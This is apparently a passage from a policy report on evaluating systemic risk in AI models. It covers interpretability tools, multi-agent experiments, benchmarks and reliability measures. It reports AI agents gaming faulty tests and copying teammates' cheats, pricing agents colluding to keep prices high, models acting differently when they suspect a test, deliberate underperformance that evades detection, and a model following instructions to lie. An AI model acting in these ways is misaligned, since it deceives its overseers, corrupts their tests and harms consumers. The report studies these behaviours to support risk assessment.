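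Other tools turn a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first describes a snapshot of internal activity in words, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The result can be checked against the original snapshot. A close match shows that the description preserved information, but not that every statement in it is true, because the training doesn't directly reward accuracy.

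The researchers therefore added a test closer to the blind audits. AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the translation tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. Nobody had planted that belief, so the researchers had no known answer to check against and looked for supporting evidence with other methods.

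Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an even narrower tool, a detector for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. It is meant to work in real time, so it could help with the silent shortcuts in Google's training run. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors in production that are based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

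### Whether opacity is a source of risk or a limit on knowledge

The Code lists a lack of explainability as a potential source of systemic risk. A sceptic could object that a model's faults cause the harm, and that opacity only makes a provider less certain how many faults there are and how serious they might be. On this view, the provider should test what the model does and allow for the remaining uncertainty. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work, because trials and long experience showed which doses were safe.

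If a model passes n independent behavioural tests without a failure, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. After a thousand clean tests, the rate could still be almost 0.3%, which would mean up to 30,000 failures a day in a service that handles ten million requests a day. Drug trials also miss rare side effects, so regulators monitor medicines after approval. The possibility of undetected failures is therefore a reason to monitor a model after release, but not a reason to reject the comparison with medicine.

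The comparison is also weaker because a model, unlike an anaesthetic, can suspect that it is being tested. Henry reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity that they associated with this suspicion, the rate of harmful actions was between 0% and 5% in most versions of the experiment, and 8% or 9% in the worst. Random changes to the model's internal activity had no such effect.

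If the true rate under the original conditions had been 8%, the chance of seeing no harmful actions in 100 scenarios would have been about 1 in 4,000. Chance therefore doesn't explain the result, and repeating the same test wouldn't have corrected it. The case doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Even in the worst version, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. But the case shows how internal evidence can correct a behavioural test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind names it as an influence on his view of how his team should work.

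Before release, opacity is better described as only hiding the propensity that the test failed to measure. Once people depend on a model, opacity can also add to the harm directly. Suppose a fault makes a benefits system wrongly reject 200 people a day. The fault affects 400 people if engineers find the cause in two days and 4,000 if they need 20, so the other 3,600 rejections are due to the delay in explaining it.

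The provider could avoid most of that delay by withdrawing the model on the first day, before anyone knows the cause. This works well if the provider runs the model itself and customers can do without it. It doesn't work for published weights, which nobody can withdraw, and it may not help if the replacement has the same fault. Opacity is therefore a more plausible source of risk where people can't easily stop using a model, or where they need reasons for its decisions in order to challenge them.

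For much of an assessment, both views lead to wider tests and a larger safety margin. They lead to different choices when two versions of a model get the same results on every test, but one is faster and the other has reasoning that people can follow. A provider that trusts its tests and regards opacity only as uncertainty would release the faster version. A provider that regards opacity as a source of risk would have a reason to choose the readable version, or to keep the faster one out of decisions that someone may later have to explain.

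If mentions of shortcuts fall during training, a provider that relies on that measure may consider the problem solved, while one that treats opacity as a source of systemic risk would also check whether the reasoning had become less informative, as it did in Google's run. The second provider would also have more reason to pay for preparations that no behavioural test requires, such as keeping old models available to investigators.

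## Experiments with several interacting models

Most of the tests described so far examine one model at a time. A deployed model may share a task with copies of itself, check another model's work or negotiate with a competitor's model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures that can result into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. To demonstrate it, the researchers adapted one copy of GPT-3.5 to US driving rules and another to Indian conventions. Drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle under the US rules and to the left under the Indian ones. Either rule works if everyone follows it. When the two adapted models drove together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while unadapted models failed in only two.

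Conflict means that agents with different goals reach a worse result than they could have by cooperating. For instance, if several fishing companies each use an agent to maximise their catch, the agents may exhaust the stock even though each did what its owner asked. Making every model obey its user therefore doesn't prevent conflict.

Collusion means that agents cooperate where people want them to compete. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites evidence from German petrol stations. Where two firms competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not after only one did.

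Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents still have goals that clash with the result people want. Conflict and collusion would then be more clearly linked to high-impact capabilities, as the AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires.

Harm can also build up among models that never communicate. If two hospitals use models from different companies and both models misread the same scan, a second opinion from the other hospital won't help the patient.

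### Different models, same wrong answers

Buying models from different companies protects against shared failures only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models in one collection, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models in the other, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

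Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models. According to the study's regression for the smaller collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their shared errors. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, they would agree on about 74%. One pair with no publicly known connection, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on more than 99% of its shared errors.

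These models had no contact, so their tendency to choose the same wrong answers more often than chance came from the models themselves, and it held across companies and question sets. But random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking the same test would probably also do this. Any mistakes in the answer key will also make two models seem to share an error when both are right.

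The measure also doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question, which a hospital would need to know. All 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If each model had an independent 50% chance of missing each question, the expected number missed by all 37 would be practically zero. Very hard questions or mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the 160.

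Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and independent random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. If every firm used the same model, it would be 75%, so variety helps a great deal, but much less than independence would. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the models' errors don't account for the whole 20%.

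Shared errors also make the common practice of using one model to grade another less reliable. In the same study, the grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked an error as correct whenever they would have made it too. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. If the link between accuracy and shared errors still holds, newer models make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

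### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that can see each other's work can copy each other's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, counting each model run that submitted work as one agent. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data.

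The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade tricking the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Writing code to pass the faulty test anyway counted as cheating. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their teammates' earlier code, which software labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty and no agent had seen another's work, 33% of agents cheated. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that didn't receive it.

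Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of copying. The records seem to have come from live teammates, and a problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt the next. In other experiments, Vaid planted the records and changed one thing at a time, which gives a fairer comparison:

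| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat added to the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat added to the record | GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| One accepted cheat added to the record | GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 21% |

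Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that agents get both permission and a method from the record, and that they can still learn the method from a rejected cheat.

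The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, but not in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This doesn't establish that one company's models are generally safer. In a study by Hu and colleagues (2026), which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. Rearranging the links made little clear difference, though the experiment had too few networks to detect a small effect.

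All of this spread happened on one programming problem. On the other problem Vaid used in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The task therefore mattered at least as much as the network, and the 44% isn't a general rate of spread. The other results are also limited to programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

The habit of cheating weakened when agents lost their context. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% and 32%). Restarting agents between tasks might therefore be an easy precaution.

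### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in charge of rival firms in a simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how demand depended on price. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing only its own price.

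The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version included repeated reminders that profit was the priority, and another included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to high prices, but under the first the firms' total profit came close to a monopolist's. To find out why, the researchers returned the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause.

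The result held with random changes in demand, products of unequal quality and different instructions for each firm. It also held after two years of progress in AI. In February 2026, agents based on GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that set production quantities rather than prices divided the market between them.

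Real competitors differ more than these agents did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied one feature at a time, mainly with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to maximise long-run profit | 22% |
| One long-run agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
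| One language-model agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three long-run agents | 36% |
| Four long-run agents | 11% |
| Five long-run agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size hardly did, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller didn't help consumers either.

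The information agents receive can matter more than the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received only summaries of their own results, and updated their pricing less often, moved their prices towards the competitive level. In further tests, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most, while the format of the agent's answer made little difference. Each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Downstream providers usually decide what information an agent receives, so two of them could get opposite results from the same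 model.

Lee's experiment is closer to a market in which sellers buy from different AI companies. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in 11 combinations, each run 20 times. The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured in some of these combinations.

| Sellers | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
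| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | None |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini and two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

In most runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. This, rather than competition, explains their low profit, and a provider that measured only profit would have missed it.

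On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. The outcome depended on which models took part. Gemini opened every run at a price of 3.00, above the other models' average, and markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. The evidence that any one mixture had an effect is weak, since most of these effects could be due to chance once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. The market with one model of each kind is the best-supported exception.

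Gemini also earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers it was paired with, because they priced slightly below it and took more of the customers. An authority that looks for the firm with the highest profit might therefore investigate the wrong one.

Studies disagree on whether it helps to tell agents not to collude. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini did respond to such an instruction. A provider shouldn't rely on an instruction alone without first testing it in the market where the agents will work.

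### Agents that buy for people

Agents can also represent both sides of a sale. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers measured how well the customer did by subtracting the price from the purchase's value, which counted only if the purchase met every requirement.

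When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Results were worse with an ordinary keyword search, though the leading companies' models still did better than picking the cheapest business with the right menu.

When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed. They also tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

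The preference for first offers appeared in every model tested, so it seems to come from the models. How much it harms customers depends on the rules of the market. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which reply first. If so, a marketplace could reduce the harm by holding all offers until a deadline. Without such a rule, if millions of people used these agents, businesses would have a reason to invest in quick replies instead of better or cheaper products.

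The customers in this study were invented, and the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date. The simulation is open source, so a provider could rerun the test on a new model.

### What a test of one model leaves out

Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. A test of GPT-5.6 Luna by itself would have found cheating in 7% of cases. That figure is accurate for an agent working alone, but it is little help in predicting how a team with a shared record would behave, because the test contains no accepted cheat for the agent to copy.

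In the pricing and shopping experiments, a grader who read one agent's output might find nothing wrong with it. A price of 1.79 isn't an error, and neither is accepting an adequate offer quickly. The harm shows up only when someone compares the whole market with a competitive one. Similarly, accuracy scores don't show whether models fail on the same questions. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly might miss the same fifth or entirely different ones.

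Testing a model with copies of itself shows only part of how it behaves when models interact. In Lee's experiment, four DeepSeek sellers captured 24% of the possible extra profit. When two DeepSeek sellers competed with two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers' figure rose to 87%. A provider that had tested its model only with copies would have greatly underestimated how far it would go along with high prices.

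### Testing against other companies' models

A provider could reasonably object that it can't foresee or control what other companies' models will do. With ten models to choose from, a market of four sellers has 715 possible combinations. Competitors also replace their models every few months, and Lee doesn't expect the ranking of models in the pricing experiment to last. Even if a provider found a dangerous combination, it couldn't retrain a rival's model.

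But a provider can learn a good deal without testing every combination. It can start with copies of its own model, which it fully controls and customers are likely to use together. It can also buy access to rival models, as Lee did. At the list prices in Lee's paper, the output from 176,000 calls across all four models cost about $36, not counting the input. More advanced models and longer tasks would cost far more, but a large AI company could afford them.

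Experiments with simple simulated partners are even cheaper and easier to repeat. Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a rule-based seller that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. The agent matched the seller's price from the third round, and by round 21 both were charging the maximum. This was a single run, but it shows that even an unintelligent partner can reveal how a model behaves. Several of Vaid's experiments used only a saved file as the "teammate".

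A model can look safer than it is when it is tested with crude simulated partners. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents, but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. Providers should therefore build simulated partners from real agents' output where they can.

A provider that cannot control rival models can still change how its own model responds to them. It can train the model to do as Claude Opus 5.5 did and report a faulty test even when a teammate has exploited it. It can also warn downstream providers about risky arrangements. Vaid, for example, recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

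The objection is hardest to answer for future models. Tests with current models as partners can identify what triggers a bad response, such as a partner accepting a cheat or opening with a high price, and later models may well behave in the same ways. But none of these experiments tested whether a model's response to current partners predicts its response to their successors, so a provider would need to repeat the tests as new models come into use.

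## Benchmarks and audits of known model inadequacies

Researchers have measured the faults of single models for much longer than they have studied groups of models, so known inadequacies are probably the best documented of the four sources. A fault usually becomes a source of systemic risk only when it persists after release, people use the model for something where the fault matters, and this use is widespread. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone in the UK the English rules for a welfare benefit. The mistake does no harm if the provider corrects it before release or if nobody asks about benefits, and little harm if the chatbot has a hundred users. But it could cost people in Scotland a great deal of money if a government website, several banks and a popular phone all run on the same model.

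### Faults and mismatches

A model has a fault if it fails at something its provider presents it as able to do. A mismatch arises when the model works as documented but someone uses it for a task that requires more than its documented abilities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work (though people often miss a model's errors), but would be unacceptable working alone.

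The Code's final wording concerns mismatches more than faults, but a provider needs evidence of both. A benchmark can reveal a fault but not what a particular job demands. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool wasn't a general-purpose model, but a provider of one can make the same mistake if it relies on its own test data.

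Some inadequacies may be similar in large and small models, which would make it harder to link them to high-impact capabilities. When the Open Data Institute tested language models on questions that citizens ask about UK public services, smaller models often did about as well as large ones such as GPT-4.1, which is now an older model.

### False statements

To measure hallucination, testers often ask factual questions that the model must answer from memory, and sort the replies into right, wrong and declined. Two invented models, each with 100 questions, show how much depends on the choice of score:

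| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Declined, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| Model B | 65 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 29% |

Model B answers more questions correctly than Model A, but it also gives two and a half times as many false answers because it guesses where Model A abstains. A score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones hides this difference, even though Model A would be safer for a benefits helpline.

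Some current models resemble Model B. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the AA-Omniscience benchmark for both factual recall and the combined index, but 15th on the measure that corresponds to the last column above. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off in a September 2026 system card, a document in which a company publishes test results for a new model. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

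Other results show clear progress. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% in OpenAI's tests, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated much less than Sonnet 4.6. Companies choose their own questions and scoring, so these figures are better for comparing one company's successive models than for comparing companies.

Declining fewer prompts can also make a product less truthful. In a 2025 NewsGuard audit of how chatbots handle provably false claims in the news, the chatbots no longer declined any prompts, and 35% of their answers were wrong.

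### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

Short-answer tests miss many of the errors a model can make when it summarises the news, such as attributing a quotation to the wrong newspaper. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to look for such errors. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on criteria such as accuracy and sourcing.

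In an evaluation of four AI assistants, 45% of the answers had significant problems. According to results reprinted by Library Learning Space, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so Gemini substantially raised the overall rate.

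The journalists tested finished products, which combine a model with a search tool and other software. This is closer to what the public uses than a test of the model alone, but it makes the cause of errors harder to find. Google couldn't tell from the 76% figure whether to retrain the model or fix how the product handles search results. The EBU and BBC also had an interest in the outcome, since they use the report to argue that publishers need more control over how AI assistants use their content. Their journalists were well qualified to spot errors but may have judged strictly.

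The audit was a second round of research, following a BBC study from February 2025. The BBC's results improved somewhat between the two, although errors remained common. The EBU then looked for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 45% figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants have moved to newer models since the audit, so the figure describes 2025 and may not hold for current products.

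For the more recent *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive topics such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. These results look better than the broadcasters', but the questions and marking differed too much to show a trend.

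### Repeated and reworded tasks

Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. Average accuracy can't reveal this kind of fault, so Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, in four groups, and apply them to 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026.

One measure of an agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two other measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do.

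Suppose an older agent always solves six out of ten tasks and never solves the other four. A newer agent has an 80% chance of solving any of the ten on each attempt. Over many attempts, the results are:

| Measure | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 60% | 33% |
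| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The newer agent is more accurate but less reliable for a company that needs a task to succeed every time. Someone who can check the results and try again would prefer it. The consistency score also has a weakness, since it gives the older agent a perfect score on four tasks it always fails. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency in the study, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest it is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

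The study tested agents on GAIA, which has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. It used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors. Agents attempted each task five times and also faced reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate tool failures.

| Group | What it measures | Result for recent models |
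|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs stay the same when an agent repeats a task | Results still vary; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when conditions change | Tool failures and new formats do little damage; rewording does more, especially in some models |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success | Average confidence is more realistic, but on GAIA agents are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
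| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so these results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models. Each benchmark was run with a single scaffold, and a better one might make the same model more reliable.

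Some of these scores can hide the information a risk assessment most needs. The score for robustness to rewording compares total accuracy before and after tasks are reworded, so an agent that gets eight out of ten tasks right both times scores perfectly even if it fails different tasks. The safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, on a scale where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a severe one counts 1. Over 1,000 tasks, an agent with 40 minor violations therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with 10 severe ones. Rabanser and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting frequency and severity separately and leaving safety out of the overall average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. Providers should report the number of severe failures as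 well as any average.

### Discriminatory bias

The most common public test of bias is BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions. Many of them describe people from different groups without giving enough information to answer. For example, a passage might describe a young man and an old man who want to book a taxi, followed by a question about which one can't use the app. The right answer is that it's impossible to tell, and a model that keeps choosing the old man is relying on a stereotype.

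Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its current models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, performed much like its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity. This could mean either that little bias remains or that the test no longer detects the remaining bias. A model can learn to answer "can't tell" when it is obviously being tested and still rank job applicants unfairly, because an employer who asks for a ranking won't accept that answer. A provider whose model helps with hiring should therefore also test it on matched applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name.

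A model can also serve some groups worse without stereotyping anyone. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six chatbots on stories from six of the BBC's regional services and found that they did worse in Hindi. Although only one of those services publishes in English, nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. Those websites may report different figures from local sources. The same weakness could therefore mislead Hindi speakers across several companies' products, and a test in English wouldn't detect it.

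### Which of the Code's items the benchmarks cover

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well public benchmarks match the Code's list of capabilities and propensities. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model to label the capabilities and propensities each question tested, allowing several per question. Their list had 13 capabilities and nine propensities, slightly fewer than the final Code.

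| Item | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Use of tools | 191 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight; self-replication or self-improvement; AI research; collusion; miscoordination | 0 each |

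Coverage of known inadequacies is shallower than this count suggests. More than four-fifths of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on which a wrong answer may show only that the model doesn't know. BBQ supplies about 96% of the bias questions, and Prandi and colleagues criticise its mainly Western view of bias and its neglect of combinations such as race and gender. None of the six benchmarks systematically checked whether a model would give the same answer the next day.

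The low counts partly reflect which benchmarks the researchers chose. They left out coding tests and SecureBio, a specialist test they list as in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their figures therefore describe popular general benchmarks and don't show that companies had ignored biological weapons. The smallest counts are also uncertain, because the researchers checked the language model's sorting against human judgements on 597 questions, too few to include many examples of an item that appears 31 times in 194,955.

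Newer work has filled some of the gaps. AISI's Zero Energy test covers offensive cyber capabilities far better than 31 quiz questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope and whether it can evade monitoring of its written reasoning. The model could deliberately underperform without detection when OpenAI pushed it to. Full Fact and Rabanser and colleagues have begun to measure how consistent models are over time and when prompts are reworded. Researchers have now studied collusion and miscoordination in experiments on pricing and shared work, but these are separate projects, and providers still lack an established benchmark for comparing models on either problem.

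Prandi and colleagues counted only capabilities and propensities, so their study didn't cover the Code's third group. A static list of questions couldn't measure most of that group anyway, since features such as access to tools depend on how somebody sets up the model.

### Whether progress will remove these faults

A provider might argue that the next model will fix most of these problems. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate is about a third of the earlier figure, and recent models judge their own average accuracy better and break fewer rules. Enough capability would also make models consistent. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would succeed on all five of five attempts about 95% of the time.

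Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They describe a test in which frontier agents tried to do open-ended AI research and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A likely reason for such a gap is that developers can train a model on millions of problems if software can grade the answers, but nobody can automatically grade an account of an election for balance.

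This would affect the three inadequacies unequally. False answers to factual questions are easy to mark, so they should continue to become less common. Misleading emphasis in a news summary, or unfair treatment that shows up only across thousands of decisions, may improve more slowly. But their evidence for the gap is still limited. Kapoor and colleagues call the research test a first result and plan to repeat it with better models. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the reliability study, so the small gains it found are not fully independent evidence for their view.

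Faults can also return in new releases. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, because it more often followed instructions to lie when the harm seemed low. In 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The evidence supports expecting fewer errors on checkable tasks, but providers still have to test each release for faults they thought they had removed.

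### From test scores to use at scale

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If a hallucination rate falls from 12.2% to 4.2% while use triples, the number of false answers stays about the same. This calculation assumes that users ask the same sort of questions as testers, but they often don't. OpenAI built some of its safety tests around difficult conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Error rates in ordinary use could be lower, or higher if people bring problems that the tests don't cover.

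The broadcasters' 45% has the same limit. It can't be multiplied by the share of people who use chatbots for news to find out how many people AI has misled, because the questions weren't a sample of what readers ask, and a missing source may leave a reader correctly informed. That share was 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which Advanced Television cites. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a higher figure for Britain from a survey by the regulator Ofcom.

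Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema examines Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little estimate of how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. The problem is probably smaller for a factual quiz than for a test of honesty or rule-breaking, because the model has less to gain by behaving differently in a quiz.

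Most benchmark scores give every question the same weight, however many people depend on the answer. A chatbot that gets 21 of 22 questions right scores 95%. If it always misses the question about Scottish benefits, every Scottish claimant who asks it gets a wrong answer, and the provider needs usage data to find out how many people that affects.

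## Usage data and incident reports

Usage data show how often people use a model in a particular setting, such as running it on a company's files without supervision. Incident reports show how often something went wrong there. A provider needs both to calculate an incident rate. Suppose it hears of ten incidents with unsupervised agents and two with supervised ones. If customers ran a million unsupervised sessions but only a thousand supervised ones, the rate is 1 in 100,000 for unsupervised sessions and 1 in 500 for supervised ones. The supervised rate is much higher, perhaps because people supervise the riskiest work.

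The companies that sell the models collect most of the evidence of both kinds, and outsiders can check little of it.

### How many people use the models, and for what

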